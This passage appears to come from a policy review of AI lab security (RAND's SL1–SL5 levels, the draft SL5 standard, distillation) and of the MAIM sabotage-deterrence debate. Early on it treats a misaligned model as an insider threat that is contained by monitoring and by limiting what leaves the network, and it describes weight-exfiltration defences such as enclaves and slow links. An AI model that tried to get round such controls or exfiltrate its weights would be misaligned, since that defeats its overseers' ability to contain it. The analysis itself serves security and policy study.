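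The argument about the lead is only partly a safety argument, because it assumes a race that the United States must win. The other two arguments would apply even if China and the United States were allies. The arguments also call for different protections. RAND's experts thought that a company could keep out well-resourced terrorist groups with much weaker measures than it would need against a leading intelligence service. A misaligned model is a threat from inside the company, and defending against it means monitoring the model and restricting what leaves the network.

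The threats from states and terrorists are connected, however, because each government that steals a model becomes another place from which someone else can steal it. Someone who doesn't care about American primacy therefore still has a reason to keep American model weights from China, and equally to keep Chinese weights from the United States.

### RAND's five levels

Most people in this debate measure security on the scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at AI companies. They grouped attackers by skill and resources and estimated what it would take to stop each group. Each level on the scale includes the requirements of the levels below it.

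| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic password and email security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on a few monitored systems; regular testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Few people with access; software that prevents bulk copying; two independent layers of defence |
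| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on what leaves the system; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; eight layers |

The experts agreed about the lower security levels but not the higher ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others said nothing would seriously hinder the best-equipped states. RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

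### What the highest level asks

The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published in March 2026. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier to give labs the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of activating it within six months of deciding to. About 100 engineers and security specialists from labs, government and data-centre companies contribute to the group's technical work.

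The buildings would follow the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and entrances that admit one person at a time. Their internal networks would not connect to the outside world. The most sensitive models would sit in "weight enclaves", further isolated within those networks, where machines would run only code the lab has tested and signed.

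One of the best defences relies on the size of a model's weights. A leading model takes up terabytes, while its written answers take up very little, so engineers can fit an enclave with a link too slow to carry the weights out. For example, one terabyte would take about three months to pass through a link of one megabit per second. But training often requires moving huge amounts of data between sites, and staff would have to carry that data on encrypted disks. The draft concedes that training a model across several distant data centres might become impossible.

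Thiergart and colleagues describe a scheme that would sort staff into five grades of sensitivity, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each successive grade. No one could perform a critical operation on a protected model alone. They call this the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearance, but they do not know whether it would be strong enough.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, because a slow link does not protect a secret that an engineer can remember. They drew on a workshop and interviews with experts, who worried most about the human risks of careless talk, bribery and planted employees. The main defence is to divide the research into compartments so that no one person knows all of it. At the top level, researchers in the most sensitive compartments could not work in any other, their employer would restrict their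 travel, and some might live on site.

Aschenbrenner is more hopeful. He estimates that only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and notes that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

### Where the labs stand

In 2024 Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought probably had the best security of any lab, rated itself at the lowest level of its own security scale. Thiergart (2025) guessed in a conference talk, *Security*, that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well behind. By 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the leading companies were broadly at SL3. These are informal judgements by different people, but together they show improvement, and all of them place the labs below the level needed to stop a determined state.

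Even SL3 has weaknesses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. They were able to use the model, which is much less serious than obtaining its weights.

Company plans have also stopped short of the highest security level. An earlier comparison, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against states, and that Anthropic did not seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4.

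SL5 may not be ready when labs first need it. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The Task Force hopes to have SL5 ready in 2028 or 2029. If both schedules hold, the world's most valuable model weights could be protected for their first year only by defences designed to stop criminals rather than states.

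### The Gladstone study

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most pessimistic assessment. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and data-centre executives. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, who assessed it as a target.

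They concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. As long as that was so, they argued, the United States had no real lead, because the Chinese government might learn of an advance at an American lab before the American government did. American agencies may not spy on American companies, and former lab employees said managers had tried to stop staff from talking to the government. The brothers also found that data centres depended on Chinese parts and were open to cheap sabotage. They blamed many of these problems on a culture that put speed first. One former OpenAI researcher told them his guess was that the company understood the risk and did not care, since nobody there would lose their job over bad security but they could lose everything by falling behind.

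Their recommendations include:

- Bring in people who have carried out state operations when designing a data centre, and not after building it.
- Build and attack small prototypes first, starting with a single chip or a group of eight.
- Move production of critical components to the United States, and commission a trustworthy replacement for the small controller chips that monitor servers, most of which come from one Taiwanese company.
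- Make attacks traceable, so that the attacker has to fear retaliation.

In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo reported for TIME that the brothers also wanted the people in charge of containing AI to have the power to block more capable systems. He noted that their study takes no position on whether the United States should launch a national project. OpenAI told him that the claims about its security seemed outdated. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, agreed with the brothers that Chinese attackers far outmatched the labs' defenders.

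The boldest finding, that China has penetrated every lab, calls for caution. The brothers sell advice on this problem, many of their sources are anonymous, and they blacked out much of the supporting detail, for good reason. They told Perrigo of one data centre from which attackers had stolen intellectual property, but that case is far from enough to establish the finding. The recommendations make sense even if China has so far stolen little.

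### The cost to research

Strict security slows everyone down, and it could slow safety research more than other work. Much safety research involves probing the newest model for misbehavior, which goes better when many people can try many things. On an isolated network, each experiment might need approval, and researchers who study a model's internal workings could not take much data off it, in case the data revealed the weights.

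Supporters of SL5 admit this. Thiergart said in her talk that dividing work into compartments, as secret government programmes usually do, would ruin productivity, and that clearances take too long. She added that the labs rely heavily on foreign researchers in roles that nobody else could fill. Harris and Harris treat the large number of Chinese nationals at American labs as a serious weakness. Thiergart wants new ways of screening people so that anyone who passes can stay, because China has the larger pool of talent and the United States needs the people it would otherwise turn away.

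Aschenbrenner replies that a country is better off advancing at 90 per cent of its former speed and keeping the results than advancing at full speed and having them stolen. In his view, no lab will accept the delay alone, because its competitors would overtake it, so all of them must accept it together. He adds that a lab forced to install extreme security in a crisis would lose far more time than one that started early.

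That addresses the worry about losing to China, though his 10 per cent is an illustration and the true figure for SL5 could be much higher. It does not address the worry that safety research will lag behind, for which the better reply is technical. RAND noted that most work with a model does not require free access to the weights file, so researchers can use the model through software that prevents copying. The draft standard also allows studies of a model's internals inside the weight enclaves, though a lab would still have to decide whose experiments to run there.

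### Whether secure labs race harder

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that security could make the world more dangerous by making AGI worth racing for. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so only philanthropists would do it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate the rest, and everyone would have a reason to hurry. Each improvement in security would move the world slightly closer to the second case.

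The post itself contains the best evidence against its argument. When it was written, governments could almost certainly steal the leading models, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build AGI. Investors evidently expected to earn enough before a theft, or despite one. The author leaves misuse out of the argument, but says the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries about misuse.

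The argument applies more strongly to governments than to companies. A state that wants a lasting military advantage gains little from a weapon its enemy can copy, so better security would make a national AGI project more attractive. Aschenbrenner predicts the opposite, that theft would produce a neck-and-neck race. Both could be right at different times. Poor security discourages a government from starting a project, but once two governments are committed, it narrows the gap between them and leaves neither time for caution.

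### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Security measures that keep spies out of AI labs can also keep out inspectors, journalists and regulators, who already had limited access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, their safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. At higher security levels, a lab would also review what its staff publish.

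Two arrangements from late 2026 suggest that secrecy and scrutiny can coexist. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had much the same access as employees. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside banks. The company can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November OpenAI described similar agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI may remove confidential details and ask for a delay.

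A company can keep its methods secret and still let outsiders examine its conduct. This would be harder at SL5, because an evaluator has to see several parts of the research to judge the overall danger, and strict compartmentalization is meant to prevent anyone from doing that. Each evaluator is also another person a spy could approach. In a government project, officials would decide who received clearance and what evaluators could publish, and evaluators might be unable to contest a classification decision the way they could argue with a company's lawyers.

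### Capability that leaks through the product

Even a lab that guards its weights and secrets perfectly can lose much of their value by selling access to its model, because competitors can use that access for distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely and legitimately distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaches its terms of use.

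In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of drawing billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hid the customer's identity. The agencies said this practice was the core of the companies' strategy and made development faster and cheaper.

The advisory is careless with some details. For example, it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models it says DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025". The general charge does not depend on that date. If the charge is right, DeepSeek's early success owed less to its own ingenuity than it seemed to, and less to the kind of theft that Aschenbrenner feared.

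Chinese companies have bought billions of answers, which also counts against the most alarming claims about espionage. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. Companies with that access would have had little reason to buy the answers. But Chinese intelligence may not share what it steals with Chinese companies, so this is only a hint.

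The agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. These measures make distillation harder but cannot stop it while anyone can buy access, and altered answers will sometimes go to honest customers. The only complete defence is to keep the best models in-house, and Thiergart asked in her talk whether a lab at SL5 could serve customers at all. Keeping models in-house may become less of a sacrifice, because she and her colleagues expect the most valuable use of these models to be research inside the lab. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy, so it is more likely to help a rival stay close behind than to put it ahead.

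### Security through normal politics

In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), Gideon Futerman accepts that better cyber-security and limits on the spread of model weights may be useful. He objects to the claim that these measures require a national emergency, arguing that governments "could easily" introduce them through normal politics, with open debate and ordinary trade-offs.

He is right up to SL3. The labs reached roughly that level by 2026 without a Manhattan Project, and defence contractors and other regulated industries already operate under comparable rules.

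SL5 is harder to reach. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal an AGI's weights even after a private company's crash security programme, and that only something like a government project would bring the odds below ten per cent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) agrees that only government has some of the necessary powers. It adds that companies will underinvest, because they pay for each extra layer of protection while society gets most of the benefit.

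But this kind of problem is familiar, and so are the agenda's proposed remedies of shared funding, guaranteed government purchases and common infrastructure. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to labs that reach a given level. Legislatures vote on such measures every year. Nuclear power stations keep armed guards as a condition of their licences, and nobody has had to nationalise them or declare an emergency to require this. Restrictions on where researchers may travel and live would be more contentious, but a legislature can debate those too.

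Futerman's "easily" is still too strong. Normal politics is slow, and secure buildings take years to plan. The people asking for the money also tend to justify it on national grounds. Some of the researchers who devised RAND's levels have since proposed a national sprint to SL5, published by the Institute for Progress, and they defend it in terms of America's strategic position. Such arguments are hard to avoid because SL5 is by definition protection against the most capable foreign states. A government can pay for it out of an ordinary budget, but it will struggle to explain why a software company needs military-level defences without saying who might attack.

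## Deterring rival AI projects by threat of sabotage

Aschenbrenner wanted labs that no foreign state could penetrate. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers would be safer if each could monitor the others' most advanced AI projects and sabotage any that came close to superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself.

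### What the strategy contains

The strategy has three parts: deterrence through MAIM, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and developers would guard their model weights and build in safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness means keeping the United States strong in the meantime, for example by making AI chips at home in case China invades Taiwan. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher and one of MAIM's main critics, calls it the linchpin of the strategy.

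The case for MAIM starts from the premise that a government would try to disable a rival's AI project if it learned that the rival was about to build superintelligence, because the project would threaten its survival whether or not the rival kept control of the system. A rival that kept control could overpower every other country, as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. If the rival lost control, the AI could destroy everyone. The rival's promises would not dissuade the government from acting. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

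Governments also have the means to disrupt rival projects. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier AI depends on data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, most labs have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Because states have both motive and means, the original paper describes MAIM as the situation they are already in, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy.

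The actions it describes form a ladder, from mild to severe:

1. Spying on the rival's project
2. Covert sabotage that slows or spoils its work
3. Open cyberattacks
4. Physical strikes on data centres
5. Wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI

States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. But North Korea still got the bomb, and none of the three targets could have devastated its attacker in return, as China or the United States could.

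Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation is unsafe if governments leave it alone. They want governments to agree on what each step of the ladder means, talk regularly about which projects they would find intolerable, and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want governments to learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. Inspections could later replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that the protection looks like a drastic escalation. They expect the arrangement to hold for some years, until governments can move to one they can verify better.

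### Why its authors reject a Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner's Project and MAIM both start from the forecast that superintelligence could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, and that an intelligence explosion is the most likely route to it. Aschenbrenner disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who propose MAIM, about what China would do while the United States was building superintelligence. He expects China to race, steal and eventually accept a deal because it knows it has lost. They think China would attack the project before then, because a government that expects permanent subjugation has little to lose by attacking.

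On this view, a big national project would make the United States less safe because it would signal a bid for dominance and gather the most important people and computers in places that foreign spies could identify. Hendrycks and Khoja even say that other states could see the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war.

Aschenbrenner could reply that a well-defended project might survive the attacks, but this depends on the security measures that he wants and MAIM's supporters do not want. He could also reply that China would not dare to attack, which is the main objection that critics have raised against MAIM.

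The two plans conflict most sharply over computer security. If labs reached SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, rivals could no longer see into them or disrupt them quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then rest only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose SL5. The nonproliferation part of the strategy is easier to reconcile with MAIM, since RAND's experts thought protection much weaker than SL5 would stop terrorists.

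### What deterrence needs

David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew up a checklist for successful deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Applied to AI, the main conditions are:

- **A visible red line.** The rival cannot reach superintelligence without crossing it, and both sides know where it is.
- **Detection in time.** The other government notices the crossing while it can still act.
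- **The ability to disable the project.** The attack has to stop the work or cost the rival more than it hoped to gain.
- **Credible will.** The rival believes that the threat is serious, even though carrying it out could start a war.
- **A reward for restraint.** A government that stops can expect its rival to stop too, and not to attack it anyway.

A threat gives no one a reason to comply if the attack will come anyway, but Abecassis raises rewards only as a subject for further research.

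Detection and action depend on a clock. Deterrence can work only if

detection + decision + action < time from red line to decisive advantage.

Suppose China treats fully automated AI research as its red line, and an American lab needs nine months after crossing it to gain a decisive advantage. Chinese intelligence takes three months to confirm the crossing, the leadership takes two months to decide to attack, and the attack takes one month to carry out. The attack is complete after six months, with three to spare. If the lab needs only four months, the same attack comes two months too late.

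Deciding whether to sabotage a rival project could be the slowest step, since a government may have to choose between risking war and accepting a danger that half the cabinet does not believe in. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which players advised the US government after the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Players who believed that the first country to get AGI would keep an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Bypassing them can save time, but the government also relies on those procedures to find errors in its intelligence.

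China can also gain time by drawing the red line earlier. If it objected when the lab began assembling the necessary computers, a year before automated research started, it would have 21 months instead of nine. But it would also be threatening many projects that would never have become dangerous.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems rather than by people with AI's help. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs designing the next generation of AI.

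Abecassis objects that this line is both too late and too unclear. Once automated research is running, a rival has almost no margin for error. Before that point, AI takes over the work gradually, and no single step seems worth a war, a problem strategists call "salami slicing". A government also cannot easily forbid only the dangerous part, because a model trained to be better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do or how much its abilities will grow with later tinkering.

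Hendrycks and Khoja give two answers. The first is that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, not days to weeks. That would leave enough time for an attack in the nine-month example, but "months" also includes the four-month example, in which the attack comes too late.

They also answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have hinted that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though the exact threshold for nuclear retaliation is unknown. Private talks could make a vague line clearer over time, and small attacks could show a rival that it had crossed one.

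They are right that a threat can work without a sharp threshold, and this answers the strongest version of the objection, that MAIM cannot function without one. But their example also counts against them. It shows that the United States deters cyberattacks on its power grid by threatening nuclear retaliation, and the same threat could protect its data centres from the severe cyberattack that MAIM expects China to threaten.

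Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or at the gathering of chips into large data centres. Those are easier to see, but the earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if automated research turns out to be too late a line, inspections could help states commit to earlier ones with wider margins. Despite the tone of the exchange, then, the two sides differ on red lines mostly over whether to start with the early line or fall back on it. A few in the field, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, would go further and use strikes to enforce a treaty that halts frontier AI.

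### Seeing what a rival is doing

Even a good line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold examined this problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published by the magazine that Hendrycks edits. He makes four points:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but new algorithms and better use of data may matter as much.
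- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it and governments can respond.
- Research takes place at many labs and sites, so there is too much to watch.
- Spying itself raises tension, partly because a spy who can judge a rival's progress can usually steal it too.

Mistaking a harmless project for a threat and missing a real threat are both dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud-computing service. In the other, American agencies miss a new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Each government knows the other may make these mistakes. A government that expects an attack has a reason to attack first, and its rival can work this out too. Either side might also lie about its progress to avoid sabotage.

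Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model, R1, surprised senior American officials. R1 shows that counting chips can mislead, but it is a weaker example of the failure he fears most, because it helped a country that was behind catch up and did not put it ahead. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also says that the critical threshold is hard to see, and calls this one of the most obvious limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons.

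Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this would be true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that their proposals would help, because the fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

Abecassis had already noted that this reasoning is circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to attack when its rival crosses the line, but it needs those inspections to know when the rival has crossed it. The only solution he sees is to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks like blackmail and could start the war everyone wants to avoid.

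Hendrycks and Khoja could escape the circle for now by relying on lax security, which lets spies supply the first information for governments to bargain from. That works only while the labs are easy to penetrate, and they are trying to tighten their security. The reply therefore does not answer Arnold for the period that matters most, when both countries believe that superintelligence is close and guard their work accordingly.

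### Whether AI deterrence can work like nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable. Everyone recognises a nuclear attack, can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's weapons survive, and its retaliatory strike gets through. Weapons do not launch themselves. Both sides understand all this in advance. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI lacks most of these features and that the rest are doubtful.

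A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why retaliation matters so much. In a nuclear standoff, striking first makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the attempt, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the first strike disarms the enemy. If I is 1, D is 100 and the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 102. If the chance falls to one in ten, the prize must be worth more than 910. As π approaches zero, no prize is large enough, and both sides wait. In the model's race to AGI, the loser has no second strike. The winner dominates it completely, or loses control of the AI and ruins both. Waiting is no longer safe, so both sides hurry.

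Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack, so it does not require weapons that survive a first strike. It also does not require certainty about who carried out the sabotage, since a government may drop a project that it expects somebody to sabotage.

This disposes of part of the list. A saboteur who acts before superintelligence exists does not need a second strike. But two problems remain.

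Attribution still matters for some of what Hendrycks and Khoja want. They hope that small attacks will communicate growing discomfort and lead to talks, and a government cannot negotiate with an attacker it has not identified. More important, a threat to stop a project depends on being able to stop it. MAIM lacks the surplus capacity of MAD, which would have worked even if many of the missiles had failed, because a handful would have destroyed enough cities.

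Mazarr makes a deeper criticism of the analogy. He argues that peace held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response to a threat.

### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Abecassis doubts that a saboteur could do more than delay a large AI project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. Physical damage is hard to do on a large enough scale. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. He has also watched players try sabotage in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Spying, cyberattacks and even missile strikes did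 not stop AI development in any game that he had seen. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and the results of a game also depend on what its designers assumed sabotage could do.

In the nine-month example, the first attack lands after six months, when the lab has three months of work left. If it sets the lab back four months, the lab then has seven months left. The second attack also takes six months to prepare, so it lands when the lab has one month left. Another four-month setback leaves the lab with five months of work, and it finishes before the third attack, 17 months after it started instead of nine. Attacks can hold the project back for good only if each one delays the lab by at least as long as the next takes to prepare.

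Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller made a related objection soon after the strategy appeared. They argued that a government which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well keep going and hope to get through. A simple calculation supports them. Say that superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, a wrecked project costs it 10, and the project has a one-in-five chance of surviving sabotage. Then racing is worth

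0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12,

while stopping is worth nothing. Sabotage would have to succeed about 91 per cent of the time before racing stopped being worthwhile. Since the prize in this debate is often world domination, 100 is probably too low relative to 10, and the true figure would be higher still.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping the race. A determined rival would have to spend money and time on defences, which would slow its research. It might choose safer methods if other states reserved their worst threats for automated AI research. If it ignored every warning, those states would at least know its intentions and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps".

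These would be real benefits, but they come from carrying out sabotage, which deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary. The "sober next steps" are presumably the upper rungs of the ladder. Abecassis predicted this drift, arguing that if sabotage can only delay a project, a government has to threaten wider punishment to deter its rival, and that this is much more likely to end in war.

The calculation also shows that Americans would be better off stopping if China stopped in return and they valued the resulting safety at 15. Delaney thinks this trade is realistic, because a Chinese government frightened enough to attack American data centres would probably also be willing to limit its own AI. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe deterrence as a route to cooperation. This is the best part of their reply. It makes MAIM depend on an agreement both sides can verify, with sabotage as the means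 of enforcing it.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the same problem as a game between the two countries. In the simplest version, both get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other regardless of what the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse, although shared dangers such as misaligned AI could make cooperation more attractive. The basic result supports Hendrycks and his co-authors' prediction that states will turn to sabotage, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage will restrain them, because both sides carry out the threat in this game.

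### Whether governments would dare

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also think the threat is not credible. As Mazarr restates the argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney add that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and that the United States might assume they were bluffing.

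Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development is concentrated and fragile, so an attacker would not need to destroy a whole industry. The lower steps of the ladder also require much less courage than missile strikes. Spies need no special reason to watch foreign labs, and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' computers. That answers the objection for spying and minor sabotage, but for the upper steps, Hendrycks and Khoja do not show that a country could disable enough of a rival's AI by conventional means, or that its leaders would accept the consequences.

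Critics also say that striking a data centre is far outside accepted behaviour, while training an AI model is an ordinary business activity. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once governments understand the stakes, as it did with nuclear weapons; mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Part of the change has already happened, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. But that attack took place in an existing war and hit countries without nuclear weapons, so it is little evidence about a first strike on China or the United States.

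Delaney put rough numbers on the whole chain of reasoning. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that China would take action that set American AI back by at least six months. If that happened, he thought it 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

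0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one person's guesses, and he had already written a critique of MAIM. Planners who accepted them would have to take the possibility seriously, but a one-in-four chance is far too low to rely on for keeping the peace.

### Which side would attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Demelash asked what would make a country start a war over AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analysed three scenarios. They concluded that the absolute probability of war is low, and that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

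Both findings are a problem for MAIM. If war is unlikely, a threat to start one is not very frightening. MAIM is also usually described as a country that is behind attacking the leader, whereas Burdette and Demelash worry more about an attack by the leader. A country with the only AGI might attack because it was stronger and wanted to stay that way, and other countries could do little to deter it.

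Hendrycks and Khoja do not address Burdette and Demelash by name, but they say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. They also say that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. They support this much higher estimate of the danger with reasoning about incentives but no comparable study of cases, so they have not answered the objection.

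The odds also depend on what leaders believe. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research and policy, concluded from Burdette and Demelash's study that AI could make war more likely if people believe it will be powerful. Anyone who advises governments therefore faces a dilemma, because helping leaders understand advanced AI may help them prepare for it but may also make them willing to fight over it. MAIM requires both governments to take superintelligence seriously. Delaney's list of policies for its supporters includes increasing China's concern about a race, though that concern could lead China to strike rather than negotiate.

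By 2026 the idea of attacking an AI project had reached mainstream Washington. In August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The report urges officials to rehearse when and how Washington might act to keep China from building AGI, with options ranging from diplomacy and spying to strikes on data centres. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI hazards with a machine-written summary, says critics widely called the proposal reckless. The entry's title overstates what Stokes proposed, since he recommended planning for a strike, not carrying one out. But China's military cannot be sure that the United States would stop at planning, and a published American plan would give it a reason to make its own.

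Stokes's report also weakens the case for attacking a rival's AI project. It finds that neither the United States nor China would automatically dominate the world by building AGI, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence, which might not always work. It adds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's. If both points are right, a government that learned of a rival's breakthrough would have time to respond without attacking.

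### Whether the danger comes from MAIM or from the race

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's most serious objection to MAIM is that it would put both countries on a hair trigger. Each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" for a moment that neither could define, and might start a war by mistake. They also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a country trying to dominate the world is the coercive one, and that stopping it is self-defense. They think most complaints about instability are really about racing to superintelligence, because states would spy, panic and consider sabotage even without MAIM. They argue that rules about escalation would make these reactions less dangerous.

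This reply answers the charge of instability only for readers who already expect governments to sabotage rival AI projects. Clearer signals and remote data centres are sensible precautions if sabotage is coming anyway, but if it is not, a doctrine that tells each country to prepare sabotage creates a new danger. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper did not clearly separate its prediction of how states will behave from its advice on how they should. One defender of MAIM, commenting under their essay, admitted that this "could have been clearer in the paper".

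Mazarr, writing after the reply, rejects the prediction. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, and in some fields much earlier than in others. No single moment would then threaten a country with defeat, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems to him to expect one. He therefore recommends that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI, keep up with each other's progress, and make their societies harder to damage. They should also disperse and defend their AI infrastructure, so that a first strike would achieve little. He calls this approach Resilient Equilibrium. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Mueller similarly recommend making the American AI industry resilient enough to reduce the temptation to attack it, without slowing its progress.

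Resilience has a clear advantage if the main danger is a war between states, because it leaves a frightened government with less to gain by striking first. It deals less well with the other danger Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, that a rival might lose control of its AI. When a country disperses, hardens and defends its AI project against foreign attack, it also prevents outsiders from stopping the project if it goes wrong. Mazarr includes alignment and control research in his programme, but he relies on each country to solve the problem at home.

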